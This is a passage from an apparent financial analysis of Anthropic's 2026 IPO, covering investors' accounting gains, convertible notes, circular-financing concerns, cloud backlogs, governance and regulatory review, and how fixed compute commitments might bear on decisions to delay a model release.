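Neither company could sell its whole stake at these prices. Amazon alone has 1.7 times as many shares as were sold in the public offering, and selling them quickly would push the price down. *IPO-Absturz vergessen* (2026), a German market report, predicts that Anthropic will soon join the Nasdaq 100. Funds that track the index would then have to buy the shares, which may increase demand somewhat.

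### One note, a gain and a loss

Amazon and Anthropic both reported very large sums from changes in Anthropic's value long before anyone could trade the shares. In a hypothetical example, an investor lends a company $1 billion through a note that lets the investor take 10 million shares instead of repayment. At $100 a share, the note is worth about $1 billion either way.

The share price then rises to $250. The 10 million shares are now worth $2.5 billion, and so is the right to receive them. No money changes hands, but both parties update their books. The investor raises the note's value from $1 billion to $2.5 billion and records a $1.5 billion gain. The company now owes something worth $2.5 billion, so it raises its liability by the same amount and records a $1.5 billion loss.

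If the investor now converts, the company issues 10 million new shares and the liability disappears, again without any cash changing hands. The company's other shareholders bear the cost, because the company has issued shares worth $2.5 billion in return for a $1 billion loan. But the company is no less able to pay its bills, and their own shares have also risen by 150%. If the price instead fell back to $100 before the investor converted, the investor would record a loss of $1.5 billion and the company would record a gain.

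The example leaves out the investor's right to ask for the $1 billion back if the shares collapse, which usually makes a real note worth a little more than the shares it converts into. It also assumes both sides agree on the share price, which is harder when the shares do not trade.

### Amazon's reported gains

Amazon counted changes in the value of its Anthropic preferred stock in its profit as they happened. It records changes in the value of its Anthropic notes in "other comprehensive income", a separate account for unrealised gains and losses, and they don't affect its profit until it converts or sells the notes.

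In the first quarter of 2026, Amazon reported a pre-tax gain of $16.8 billion on Anthropic. Nolan reports that $12.3 billion of it came from Amazon raising the value of its holdings after Series G. The other $4.5 billion probably came from notes that Amazon converted into preferred stock that quarter, since conversion moves accumulated gains from the separate account into profit. Amazon recorded these gains because its stake had become more valuable, not because Anthropic had paid it.

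The second quarter brought a much larger gain, because Series H more than doubled the share price. Amazon reported $53.4 billion of pre-tax other income, mainly from Anthropic, which was almost twice the $27.5 billion operating income from its actual businesses. Upward adjustments to the preferred stock made up $50.5 billion of this. The change in the value of that stock over the six months to September 30 fits almost exactly:

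$32.0 billion (March 31) + $10.0 billion (new purchases) + $50.5 billion (adjustments) = $92.5 billion (September 30)

Anthropic held no funding round in the third quarter, so Amazon had no new price to use and adjusted the value of its Anthropic preferred stock by only $39 million. Amazon's businesses had one of their best quarters. Amazon (2026) reported that operating income rose from $17.4 billion to $28.1 billion, but net income fell slightly to $20.7 billion. The main reason for the fall was that the same quarter of 2025 had included $9.5 billion of gains on Anthropic.

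Lichtenberg puts Amazon's gains on private investments at $62.9 billion for the first nine months of 2026. The three adjustments to the preferred stock, of $12.3 billion, $50.5 billion and $39 million, account for nearly all of that.

Amazon's notes rose in value by even more, but most of that increase did not appear in its profit. Amazon valued the notes at $42.2 billion at the end of March and, according to Cape Fear Advisors, at $146.2 billion at the end of September. That $104 billion increase was larger than all the Anthropic gains in Amazon's profit for the year so far.

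None of this paid for data centres. In the twelve months to September, Amazon's free cash flow (the cash left after running the business and buying equipment) was negative $42.4 billion.

Amazon's fourth-quarter profit could include a larger gain than any so far. Its preferred stock in Anthropic converted into about 1.64 billion Class N shares at the offering. US accounting rules generally require companies to value shares that have a market price at that price and to include any change in value in profit. At $114.44 each, Amazon's shares would be worth $188 billion, about $96 billion more than its accounts showed in September. The actual figure will depend on the price on December 31.

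### Alphabet's gains

Alphabet reported a $99 billion gain on its equity investments in the second quarter without saying how much came from Anthropic, but the share counts allow an estimate. Google owned about 1.65 billion Anthropic shares before the placement, after adjusting for the stock split in September. Its probable Series H purchase accounts for 170 million of these, so it held about 1.48 billion before that round. The valuations imply that the price rose from about $25.85 to $58.90:

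1.48 billion shares × $33.05 ≈ $49 billion

So Anthropic probably produced about half of Alphabet's gain. The same method gives $51.5 billion for Amazon's preferred stock, and Amazon reported $50.5 billion, so the estimate for Alphabet should be close.

Lichtenberg also mentions a $117 billion unrealised gain that Alphabet has reported on its "private stake". Anthropic cannot have accounted for all of it if Alphabet used the Series H price, which was still the latest in September. At that price, Google's Anthropic shares were worth about $97 billion, only $74 billion more than it had paid. The rest must have come from other investments, and SpaceX is the obvious candidate.

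### Anthropic's matching losses

Anthropic must include changes in the value of Amazon's notes in its own results. According to Rijo, it reported a net loss of $80.7 billion in the first half of 2026, but an operating loss of only $693 million. About $80 billion of the net loss came from items outside its operations, and the business nearly broke even before those items.

Mowshowitz attributes that $80 billion to the notes, whose value rose with Anthropic's shares, and notes that Anthropic took in $3.9 billion more cash than it spent in the same six months. By the end of September, the charge for the notes had reached $94.3 billion for the year. Cape Fear Advisors quote Anthropic as attributing the charge to "increases in our enterprise valuation", which means the reported loss would have been smaller if the company's prospects had worsened.

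Unlike the two sides in the invented example, Amazon and Anthropic valued the notes differently. On September 30, Anthropic valued them at $130.5 billion, or about $70.91 for each share they convert into. Amazon valued them at $146.2 billion, or $79.44 a share. The notes had no market price, so each company had to make its own estimate. Amazon's took into account "anticipated securities offerings", while Anthropic's has to reflect the chance that it fails to pay its debts, which would lower the value. Neither company has explained the full $15.7 billion gap. The offering price was higher than both estimates.

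The notes that converted in November will cause no more losses, but they covered only 16% of the shares. The rest remain a liability in Anthropic's accounts, which grows by about $1.5 billion for each dollar the share price rises. If the price ended the year at $114.44, Anthropic would have to report a fourth-quarter charge of about $67 billion on the remaining notes, nearly four times its third-quarter revenue. Mowshowitz considers the notes "already de facto converted", which is wrong for accounting purposes but nearly right economically, since Amazon would be foolish to take $5 billion in cash instead of shares worth more than $100 billion.

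## Is this circular financing?

In circular financing, a supplier funds a customer that spends the money on the supplier's products. Amazon, Google and Microsoft have all invested in Anthropic, and Anthropic buys computing capacity from all three, so the description fits. How much this matters depends on whether Anthropic could pay for the capacity without their investments, and on how much each provider would lose if demand for Claude fell.

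The term "circular financing" does not imply fraud. In a sham trade, two companies pass the same money back and forth and nobody receives anything useful, whereas AWS delivers working chips that Anthropic uses to train Claude and answer paying customers' requests.

### How a loop can inflate demand

Suppose a supplier buys $10 billion of a customer's shares, and the customer spends all of it on computing that costs the supplier $6 billion to provide. The supplier now has $6 billion less cash, but its accounts show $10 billion of revenue, a $4 billion profit and $10 billion of shares. It has done well if the shares are worth what it paid. If they turn out to be worthless, the supplier has given away computing that cost it $6 billion, and its revenue from the deal was not evidence that anyone else wanted to pay for that computing.

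In *Circular Financing Doesn't End with Nvidia*, the economist Baker (2026) argues that Amazon's and Alphabet's investments helped Anthropic buy computing power from them. Anthropic could spend the cash directly on its computing bills, and the two companies' support made other investors more willing to put in money. Baker sees nothing wrong with investing in a promising customer, but thinks people should know that a substantial part of what Anthropic pays these companies comes directly or indirectly from the companies themselves. He counts only $5 billion from Amazon in 2026, half of what it invested.

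A second criticism is that the arrangement exposes supplier and customer to the same shock. In June, the PitchBook analyst Rolfes (2026) warned in *Anthropic* that Amazon and Google were Anthropic's largest investors and also its largest sources of revenue, because they resell Claude. If either pulled back, Anthropic would lose both sales and financial support. A slump in demand for Claude would also hurt the providers, by reducing their cloud orders and the value of their Anthropic shares.

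Supporters of such deals answer that advanced chips are scarce and data centres are expensive. According to the trade publication Capacity, they see pairing a long purchase commitment with financing as simply the way to secure supply. The technology site Built In says a developer also gets computing power within weeks instead of spending months or years raising money. These benefits explain why the companies make the deals, but they don't reduce the shared risk.

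### Lucent and Winstar

The usual historical comparison is with telecom equipment makers, which lent money to their own customers around 2000. In 1998, Lucent, one of the largest, agreed to lend up to $2 billion to Winstar, a young broadband company building a network with Lucent's equipment. By September 2000, Lucent's loan commitments and guarantees to all its customers had reached about $8.1 billion, or 24% of its annual revenue of $33.8 billion.

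Winstar went bankrupt in April 2001, owing Lucent about $700 million. A US bankruptcy court later found that Lucent had pressed Winstar to buy equipment it did not need, so that Lucent could report higher sales. Other customers failed or cut their orders in the same period, and by 2002 Lucent's annual revenue had fallen to $12.3 billion.

Relative to AWS revenue, Amazon has committed more to its customers than Lucent did. It has invested or promised up to $33 billion for Anthropic and $50 billion for OpenAI. The $83 billion total is about 45% of AWS's annual revenue, based on the $184 billion annual rate Amazon reported in the third quarter. But Amazon also has a large retail business, and the total is only about 10% of the whole company's annual revenue.

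Lucent also lent its money, to companies that had never made a profit, whereas Amazon has mostly bought shares in Anthropic or notes that it expects to convert into shares. Amazon could still lose everything it paid. But Anthropic doesn't have to repay shareholders, so Amazon's investment adds to the debts that could bankrupt Anthropic only if some notes mature without being converted.

Anthropic also has more places to raise money than Winstar had. In Global Finance's *AI’s Financial Circle Game*, the finance professor Bryan Routledge points out that venture capital and private equity are much bigger than in the late 1990s. He suggests that AI companies may still prefer money from suppliers, partly because suppliers understand the technology. If he is right, an investment from a supplier is a weaker sign that nobody else would invest than it was in 2000.

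The telecom companies also built far more network capacity than anyone needed. In late 2026, by contrast, AI computing is scarce. *AWS vs Azure vs Google Cloud* (Sean, 2026) reports that all three cloud providers say they cannot add capacity as fast as customers sign contracts for it. This is good evidence of demand, but it is not fully independent, because Anthropic and OpenAI are among the customers waiting.

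### The investments against the purchases

The $33 billion Amazon could invest equals 30% of the $110.0 billion Anthropic must spend with Amazon. The $18 billion Amazon had paid by the end of June equals 16%. The table shows the same comparison for Google and Microsoft. For Google, it includes earlier investments of about $3.3 billion and a probable $10 billion Series H purchase. Microsoft's payments are an estimate.

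| | Paid by June 30, 2026 | Maximum investment | Anthropic's minimum purchases | Paid, as share of purchases | Maximum, as share of purchases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $18.0 billion | $33.0 billion | $110.0 billion | 16% | 30% |
| Google | $23.3 billion | $43.3 billion | $121.3 billion | 19% | 36% |
| Microsoft | $2.5 billion | $5.0 billion | $44.9 billion | 6% | 11% |
| Total | $43.8 billion | $81.3 billion | $276.2 billion | 16% | 29% |

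Even if the providers invest the maximum and Anthropic spends all of it with them, Anthropic has to find about 70% of the minimum payments elsewhere. Amazon's investment would probably cover less than 30% of the minimum payments to Amazon, because its first $8 billion came before the current contract and the $25 billion it promised in April is 23% of the minimum.

These ratios also don't show timing. The providers invest early, while Anthropic's payments run until 2033 or 2036. Amazon and Google put in about $40 billion in 2026 alone, and the three minimums average $34.2 billion a year. If Anthropic had no other money, that cash could have covered more than an average year's minimum payments, and the circular part of the arrangement would have looked much larger in its first year than over its whole life.

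### Who has been paying the bills?

Anthropic's revenue would have covered its compute bill without the cloud providers' investment. In the first nine months of 2026, it earned $33.2 billion in revenue and spent about $18.8 billion on compute and infrastructure, a difference of more than $14 billion.

| First half of 2026 | Amount |
|---|---|
| Compute and infrastructure spending | $9.0 billion |
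| Revenue | $16.3 billion |
| Cash flow before money from investors | $3.9 billion |
| Cloud providers' investments | About $32.5 billion |
| Other investors' money in Series H | $50 billion |

The cloud providers invested more than three times what Anthropic spent on compute in those six months. Anthropic's cash flow was positive, so it did not need to spend their money, though a critic could take the size of their investment as proof of circular financing. Anthropic held $131.9 billion at the end of September, or about $88 billion after subtracting everything the three providers had ever invested.

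The criticism fits Anthropic's earlier years better. Kahn reports that revenue rose 1,300% between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, which implies revenue of about $1.2 billion in the first half of 2025. Anthropic was then spending roughly twice its revenue on compute, so customers' payments could not have covered the bill. Amazon invested $8 billion through notes between 2023 and 2025, and that money probably helped pay for AWS capacity.

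Anthropic's revenue from customers is also partly tied to the cloud providers. Their marketplaces supplied 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11% in 2023, according to EconoTimes. Most of this probably comes from businesses that reach Claude through AWS, Google Cloud or Azure, but the providers also buy Claude for their own products. The providers keep part of what they collect. *Anthropic & OpemAI > half of $2 trillion in Cloud Co backlogs* (Parekh, 2026) quotes a report by the news site The Information that Anthropic expected them to keep nearly $2 billion in 2026 and another $6 billion in 2027.

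Before the S-1 appeared, Rolfes estimated that Amazon and Google might account for 15% to 30% of Anthropic's revenue. Removing 30% of revenue for the first half of 2026 would leave $11.4 billion, still more than the compute bill. Removing all marketplace sales would leave about $8.5 billion, slightly less than the bill, but would ignore every business that buys Claude through a cloud provider. Rolfes also argues that accounting between related companies can't explain more than 1,000 customers that each pay over $1 million a year.

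Most of Anthropic's capital has also come from investors other than the three cloud providers. The providers' $43.8 billion is about 31% of the $141 billion that Mowshowitz found Anthropic had raised by October. After the public offering and the private placement in November, their share fell to about 21%. The $50 billion that other investors put into Series H came from companies that don't sell Anthropic cloud capacity, though the memory chip makers among them also gain when Anthropic buys more computing.

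Baker's indirect effect is harder to measure. Amazon's backing probably reassured other investors in 2023, when Anthropic had little revenue. By November 2026, the public could read audited accounts and hundreds of pages of risk disclosures, so Amazon's approval was unlikely to still be the main reason to pay $83 a share.

Another test is whether the providers overpaid for their shares. A supplier could secretly subsidise a customer this way, because the excess would work like a rebate on the supplier's products. Amazon and Google bought their Series G-2 stock cheaply in the spring, and in Series H they most likely paid the same price as outside investors.

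### Were the two deals separate?

The word "Separately" in Amazon's April announcement would be a good answer to the charge of circular financing if neither the investment nor the AWS contract depended on the other.

The word in the press release fairly describes the $10 billion that Amazon invested in 2026, because Amazon did not have to deliver any capacity before it bought the stock, but it does not fit the other $15 billion, which the delivery milestones tie to the AWS contract. Amazon's quarterly report to regulators describes this condition and is better evidence than the press release's wording.

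The link is still looser than in a typical supplier loan, because Anthropic can spend the money anywhere once it has drawn it. Amazon's Series H purchase loosened the link further by replacing $5 billion of conditional funding with cash that Anthropic received at once.

### Broadcom's notes

Anthropic's agreement with Broadcom is much closer to what Lucent did. Broadcom leases AI chips to an Anthropic subsidiary and has agreed to accept up to $42 billion of notes instead of rent. Rijo found that Anthropic can use the notes only to pay the quarterly fees under that lease and can never draw the money in cash, so Broadcom's credit always pays for Broadcom's own equipment.

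The notes carry 9% interest, which rises to 13% for notes issued during what the contract calls a "Breach Period". Anthropic does not pay this interest in cash each quarter. Broadcom adds it to the debt, which then earns interest itself. If Anthropic used notes for $1 billion of rent and paid nothing for five years, it would owe this much at the normal rate:

$1 billion × (1 + 0.09/4)²⁰ ≈ $1.56 billion

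At 13%, it would owe about $1.90 billion. But Anthropic owes no interest on the cash Amazon and Google paid for its shares, and never has to repay it.

| | Amazon's and Google's share purchases | Broadcom's notes |
|---|---|---|
| What Anthropic receives | Cash | Credit against chip rent |
| What it can pay for | Anything | Only Broadcom's lease fees |
| Interest | None | 9%, or 13% during a Breach Period |
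| Repayment | None | Principal and accumulated interest |
| Supplier's main risk | The shares lose value | Anthropic cannot repay |

Anthropic may not have used the notes yet. Cape Fear Advisors found that Amazon held every Anthropic note outstanding on September 30. Anthropic had plenty of cash and little reason to borrow at 9%. The agreement would matter more if Anthropic ran short of cash, because it could keep its chips while its debt to the chip supplier grew.

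Suppliers have also supported Anthropic's expansion without providing the money themselves. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes a deal in which outside investors committed to lend $34.5 billion for more than 1 gigawatt of Google's TPUs. A company set up for the purpose buys the chips, leases them to Anthropic for five years and uses the rent to repay the investors. Broadcom has promised to cover part of the loss on $30 billion of the debt if Anthropic stops paying.

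Investors lent the other $4.5 billion against Anthropic's payments without such a promise, charging 8.5% interest, compared with 5.75% on the largest protected part. Their rate is higher partly because they are also repaid last. Still, the loans suggest that Anthropic's suppliers make borrowing cheaper and easier, and that some lenders would take the risk without them.

### Anthropic's orders in the cloud backlogs

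When Anthropic signs a contract with a minimum spend, the provider can add that amount to its backlog of undelivered orders long before it receives any money. As it delivers the capacity, it moves that part of the backlog to revenue. Investors read a growing backlog as a sign of future sales, but the figure does not show whether a customer is paying from its own earnings or with the provider's investment.

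The AWS contract could add $110 billion to Amazon's backlog in one quarter and then take almost ten years to turn into revenue. The table compares Anthropic's minimums with the backlogs Sean reports for September 30. For AWS and Microsoft, it also adds OpenAI's contracts, using AIStockWire's tally.

| | Backlog | Anthropic's minimum | Anthropic's share | Anthropic and OpenAI together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
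| AWS | About $578 billion | $110.0 billion | 19% | About 43% |
| Google Cloud | $560.8 billion | $121.3 billion | 22% | Not known |
| Microsoft | $677 billion | $44.9 billion | 7% | About 44% |

These shares are approximate and may be slightly high. The contracts are counted at full value, although the providers have already delivered some of the capacity, and Google's minimum probably rose after September. Microsoft's backlog also covers all its commercial products, including office software, so AI companies' share of its cloud orders alone must be higher.

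Google may depend on Anthropic more than the table suggests. The Decoder's *Anthropic commits $200 billion to Google Cloud over five years* relays a report from May that Anthropic accounted for more than 40% of Google's backlog, then about $460 billion. The S-1 minimum gives a much lower share, but it excludes the $125 billion to $150 billion of TPU capacity for 2028 to 2031. If Google supplied all of that capacity and counted it in its backlog, Anthropic's share would be 44% to 48%. Other companies will supply some of it, so the actual share should be lower.

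*Hyperscaler Backlog Soars to $2.33 Trillion* (Evans, 2026) responds to worries about a bubble by arguing that each provider has a broad and diverse set of customers. The $2.33 trillion covers Microsoft, Oracle, Google Cloud and AWS. OpenAI's and Anthropic's known contracts with the four come to about $965 billion, or roughly 40% of the total. Evans is right that most of the orders come from other customers, but few industries would consider an order book diverse when it depends this much on two young companies.

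Outsiders also have trouble tracing the connections. Cape Fear Advisors compared Anthropic's prospectus with its partners' 2026 filings and counted eighteen supply, investment and hosting relationships. Both companies named each other in only four of them. An investor reading only Alphabet's reports could not tell that the unnamed private company Alphabet has promised to fund is also a major Google Cloud customer.

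### If demand for Claude fell short

The consequences would depend on why demand fell. If customers left Claude for a rival's model, the rival would need more computing, and the cloud providers could rent it some of the capacity Anthropic no longer wanted. Amazon and Microsoft already sell to OpenAI, and Google has its own model, Gemini, to run. The situation would resemble the telecom crash only if businesses cut their spending on AI generally. OpenAI and Anthropic would then probably both want less computing, and the providers would have few other customers large enough to replace them.

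Either shock would affect Anthropic first. Its revenue would fall while it still owed its minimum payments. But it had roughly $250 billion after November's share sales and could use that to make the payments, so the providers would probably not lose much revenue immediately.

If Anthropic failed, Amazon's loss of cloud sales would be small at first. Cape Fear Advisors calculate that Anthropic's average yearly minimum cloud spending equals 1.5% of Amazon's revenue. Amazon's stake in Anthropic is a much bigger risk. In its accounts, Amazon valued its Anthropic shares and notes at $238.7 billion in September, more than twice Anthropic's ten-year minimum spending. Amazon would lose most of that value in the same period as it lost Anthropic's orders.

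Amazon is also spending heavily on the assumption that demand will keep growing. *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results* (D'Innocenzio, 2026) reports that chief executive Andy Jassy still expected $220 billion of capital spending in 2026 and AWS growth of 40% in each of the next two years. Amazon's free cash flow was already negative. If AI demand fell before its new data centres were full, Amazon would have less revenue to pay for them, even if Anthropic kept up its payments.

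Anthropic's yearly minimum is about 4.1% of Alphabet's revenue, so Google would lose more sales relative to its size. Google also has obligations that could grow in a slump. Epoch AI found that five data-centre projects for Anthropic have raised about $15.2 billion of debt, and that Google has promised to cover part of the losses if Fluidstack, which rents the buildings for Anthropic's use, stops paying. If Anthropic failed, Google could lose a cloud customer and much of its investment, and also have to cover part of the losses from Fluidstack's unpaid rent.

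Microsoft has the least to lose from Anthropic alone. Anthropic's yearly minimum equals 2.1% of Microsoft's revenue, Microsoft's stake in Anthropic is small, and OpenAI has committed more than five times as much to Microsoft as Anthropic has.

Broadcom is far more exposed than any of the three. Anthropic's yearly commitment equals about 39% of Broadcom's revenue, and Broadcom could owe up to $29 billion to the investors who financed the TPUs. If Anthropic had also begun paying rent with notes instead of cash, Broadcom would be waiting for repayment from a customer that could no longer afford its chips.

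The shock could also start with the suppliers. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that $213.8 billion of Anthropic's commitments either depend on conditions, such as a supplier finding finance or facilities, or give a party the right to terminate. Anthropic expects to pay nearly all of this after September 2027. If lenders lost confidence in AI before then, some of the data centres might never open. Anthropic would owe less, but it could run short of computing power even if its customers still wanted Claude.

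## How much influence do the cloud providers have over Anthropic?

Amazon and Google together own about 28% of Anthropic, but their shares carry no votes and neither is known to have a seat on its board. Their influence comes mainly from their business with Anthropic, which rents much of its computing power from them and gets close to half of its revenue through cloud marketplaces.

### Shares without votes

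Lichtenberg reports that Amazon and Google hold only Class N stock, which has no votes except where the law requires them. Under this narrow exception, Delaware law generally gives a class of stock its own vote if a company wants to change its charter in a way that harms that class in particular. Amazon and Google probably hold most of the Class N stock, so they could probably block such a change, but they cannot use this vote to choose a director.

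Amazon cannot vote its Class N shares. The shares generally gain votes only when an unaffiliated buyer acquires them, so moving them to an Amazon subsidiary would not give them votes.

Anthropic has five classes of common stock, three of which exist only to allocate votes.

| Class | Holders | Claim on profits | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public and other ordinary shareholders | Yes | 49.9% of the general shareholder vote |
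| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | Yes | None, except where the law requires |
| F | The seven co-founders, through a joint company | No | 50.1% of the general shareholder vote |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | No | Elects a majority of the board |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | No | Certain limited matters |

Ordinary voting shares would not give the two providers much control either. If each Class N share had the same vote as a Class A share, the providers' 28% of the stock would give them about 14% of the general vote (28% of 49.9%). That vote elects only three of the seven board members, according to Zinner, and the founders can decide who fills all three seats.

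The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects the other four directors. Its trustees have no financial interest in Anthropic and choose their own successors, so a shareholder cannot buy a seat on the Trust. Mowshowitz points out that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust, but the cloud providers have no part in that either.

Amazon said in 2024 that it would not have a seat on Anthropic's board. Legal filings in the US government's search monopoly case against Google showed in 2025 that Google had no voting rights, board seat or board observer (a representative who attends meetings without voting) at Anthropic.

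Rijo lists an investors' rights agreement among the S-1 exhibits, but it is not clear which rights to information, if any, Amazon and Google still have under it. Such agreements often entitle large investors in a private company to regular financial statements, and that right usually ends when the company goes public and has to publish them anyway. Google presumably receives some revenue figures under its financing agreement, because its funding depends on revenue targets.

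The financing and supply contracts give the providers powers that their shares do not. Google, for example, has the right to defer funding. Zinner notes that having these rights doesn't show that any supplier has used them to pressure Anthropic.

### Supplier, shareholder, reseller and competitor

In its final prospectus, Anthropic describes Amazon, Google and Microsoft as companies that "simultaneously serve as our investors, customers, distribution partners, and competitors". It warns that the resulting conflicts of interest are "difficult to fully anticipate or mitigate".

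Google sells its Gemini models to many of the businesses that Anthropic wants as customers, and Amazon sells its own Nova models. Both also resell Claude through their cloud marketplaces, as Microsoft does.

The table shows the growth in the marketplaces' share of Anthropic's revenue, which EconoTimes reports was 48% in the first half of 2026. The annual revenue figures come from *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026). The 2024 and 2025 shares come from *Anthropic 2万亿美元IPO自揭软肋* (龙), a Chinese article relaying what Reuters found in a confidential draft of the prospectus.

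| Period | Revenue | Share through cloud marketplaces | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $41 million | 11% | About $5 million |
| 2024 | $386 million | 32% | About $124 million |
| 2025 | $4.6 billion | 47% | About $2.2 billion |
| January to June 2026 | $16.3 billion | 48% | About $7.8 billion |
| July to September 2026 | $17.0 billion | About 40% | About $6.8 billion |

The last row is a calculation. Lichtenberg gives the marketplaces' share as 44% for the first nine months of 2026, so it must have fallen to about 40% in the third quarter. Marketplace sales were still growing quickly, but Anthropic's other sales grew faster.

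Reuters estimated the providers' fees at about $351 million in 2025, or 16 cents for each dollar of marketplace sales. Lichtenberg cites a Bloomberg report that fees to these partners increased by $2.7 billion in the first half of 2026. If all of that came from marketplace sales, the providers kept at least 35 cents per dollar. The fees may also cover other arrangements, so this does not prove that the rate doubled.

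For sales through cloud marketplaces, Anthropic counts the customer's full payment as revenue and the provider's cut as a marketing cost. OpenAI has told investors that this inflates Anthropic's revenue by billions of dollars. Anthropic replies that accounting rules require it because it sets the price and delivers the service. Subtracting the fees makes Anthropic look only slightly less dependent on the marketplaces, whose share of its 2025 revenue falls from 47% to about 43%.

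The cloud providers also collect customer payments for Anthropic. At the end of 2025, customers owed Anthropic $909 million, and Amazon and Google were collecting 60% of it. Anthropic warns that a dispute or delay involving these payments could hurt its cash flow, even when it has its own contract with the customer.

Anthropic's prospectus also says that selling through the cloud providers gives them "visibility into our pricing and commercial terms across the platforms they operate". It adds that they may gain insights that help their own models, and may put their own compute needs, or those of rivals they have invested in, ahead of Anthropic's. Amazon, for example, has also invested in OpenAI, so when chips are short it has to choose between two customers that it partly owns.

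The same prospectus presents these partnerships as a strength, because Anthropic thinks the providers' sales networks reach more businesses than any single company could easily reach directly. Both descriptions can be true. If Amazon stopped selling Claude, some customers would buy it from Anthropic or another cloud, so Anthropic would not lose all of its marketplace revenue. But a large company may need months to approve a new supplier, and Amazon could offer it Nova in the meantime.

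Amazon has a financial reason not to do this, because it would lose its fees and damage to Anthropic would reduce the value of its stake, which is worth well over $100 billion. Quieter favouritism, such as giving Nova a better position in the marketplace, would cost Amazon much less and be hard for Anthropic to prove.

### Does using several kinds of chip give Anthropic bargaining power?

Anthropic can run Claude on Amazon's Trainium, Google's TPUs and Nvidia's GPUs, so it can place its next order with whichever supplier offers the best terms. Few AI developers can credibly threaten to switch suppliers this way. That leverage probably helped Anthropic in the spring of 2026, when Amazon and Google agreed within weeks of each other to invest and to supply large amounts of computing capacity.

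Anthropic can threaten to move only the spending above its minimum commitments. Suppose it plans to spend $20 billion with Google in a year when its minimum is $16.5 billion. It can threaten to take away $3.5 billion, but it owes the rest even if another supplier is cheaper. The minimums run well into the 2030s, so Anthropic has the most power to choose before it signs a contract.

Scarcity further weakens Anthropic's bargaining power, because a supplier that cannot meet demand can easily replace a lost order with another customer's. Anthropic's expensive short-term purchases in the third quarter suggest that having three kinds of chip to choose from did not get it a low price when it needed capacity quickly.

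Moving work to a different kind of chip also takes engineering effort. A trained model is essentially a very large set of numbers, which engineers can copy from one data centre to another. But they have to rewrite the code that makes the model run fast on a particular kind of chip. They also have to divide the model differently, because chips differ in how much memory they have and how they connect to one another. Then they must check that the answers are just as good, since small differences in rounding can add up.

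In September 2025, Anthropic traced several weeks of poorer answers from Claude to three separate bugs, some of which affected only its TPU servers. One bug occasionally made Claude insert Thai or Chinese characters into replies to English questions.

The only available estimate of switching costs is for changing suppliers, not chips. Before the S-1 appeared, PitchBook (2026) estimated that an emergency move away from SpaceXAI's capacity would cost Anthropic $3 billion to $5 billion, including the cost of duplicate capacity, reorganising its systems and slower service. That is only about one to one and a half months of what Anthropic now expects to pay SpaceXAI. However, the arrangement has grown since the estimate, and moving from Nvidia's GPUs to Trainium or TPUs could require more new code.

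Anthropic could also gain independence by owning data centres, but it owns very little. Global Data Center Hub found that Anthropic spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, about 5% of what it spent on compute and infrastructure. Its plan for partner-run data centres, Anthropic Direct, would make it less reliant on the cloud providers for data centre space. If many of those sites use TPUs, as its chip leases suggest, it will still depend on Google's chip designs.

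Anthropic has bargaining power over new orders but little over existing ones. The providers probably have the most influence through timing. The contracts require them to supply capacity, but a delay of a few months could hurt Anthropic badly without being a serious enough breach to let it end the contract.

### What competition authorities have found

Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) reviewed both partnerships in 2024 and concluded that neither qualified for investigation under UK merger law. To qualify, a deal must be large enough and give one company at least "material influence" over the other's policy.

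In September 2024, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) found that Amazon's partnership with Anthropic was too small to qualify for merger review, because Anthropic's UK turnover did not exceed £70 million and the two companies' combined share of supply did not reach 25%. Anthropic's worldwide revenue in 2023 was $41 million. The CMA cleared Google's partnership in November 2024 for a different reason: it found that Google had not acquired material influence over Anthropic.

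The CMA's Amazon decision is a poor guide to 2026. The UK raised its turnover threshold to £100 million in 2025, but that is only about 0.2% of Anthropic's annualized third-quarter revenue. The reasoning in the Google decision is still more relevant, because Google's shares in Anthropic still have no votes. But the CMA can also consider commercial and financial ties when it judges influence, and those ties are much larger than they were in 2024.

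In January 2024, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) demanded information about AI partnerships from Anthropic, OpenAI, Amazon, Microsoft and Google's parent company. A year later, FTC staff reported that the partnerships gave cloud providers equity, a share of revenue and, to varying degrees, rights to be consulted or to exercise some control. The AI developers also had to spend much of the invested money on their investors' clouds.

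The staff were concerned that such deals could limit other companies' access to computing power and engineers, make it harder for developers to switch providers, and give the providers sensitive information. They did not conclude that anyone had broken the law. Anthropic's prospectus now confirms part of the concern about information, and the company's minimum commitments have made switching harder. But Anthropic can spend the money Amazon invested in 2026 wherever it likes.

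In November 2024, as part of its antitrust case over Google's search business, the Justice Department proposed making Google sell its stake in Anthropic. Anthropic objected, and in March 2025 the department dropped the idea and asked instead for advance notice of Google's future AI investments.

Non-voting stock may also have let the cloud providers make the 2026 purchases without notifying regulators. US law requires companies to notify the government before many large purchases of voting shares, but generally not before purchases of shares that cannot vote for directors. Regulators can still investigate such a purchase on their own initiative.

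It is unclear whether any authority is reviewing the 2026 investments. *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, Axios, 2026) reports that the FTC sent its demands on the day Anthropic published its S-1, but that investigation concerns safety rather than the providers' stakes. Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC when it opened the earlier inquiry, said in November that the stakes create "the deep kind of conflicts" that had worried regulators.

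### Do fixed bills make it harder to slow down?

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation whose stated purpose is to develop advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. PBS News' *Anthropic files for potentially the biggest IPO ever* (2026) reports that, weeks before the filing, chief executive Dario Amodei published an essay calling for slower development of the most advanced models. Critics quoted in McQue's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) expect the listing to test the company's commitment to put safety first.

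The compute contracts could also test it. In a passage of the S-1 that Kahn quotes, Anthropic says it must "expand revenue rapidly" to meet its commitments. No public evidence shows that a compute bill has changed a safety decision at Anthropic, so what follows is inferred from its incentives.

Suppose a new model would bring in an extra $5 billion in its first quarter and need $2 billion of computing to serve customers. Anthropic's safety team finds a problem, and the company considers delaying the release by three months.

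| Type of compute contract | Revenue lost | Saved or earned from the capacity | Cost of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic can cancel | $5 billion | $2 billion | $3 billion |
| Fixed, and the capacity sits idle | $5 billion | Nothing | $5 billion |
| Fixed, but older models use the capacity | $5 billion | $1.5 billion | $3.5 billion |

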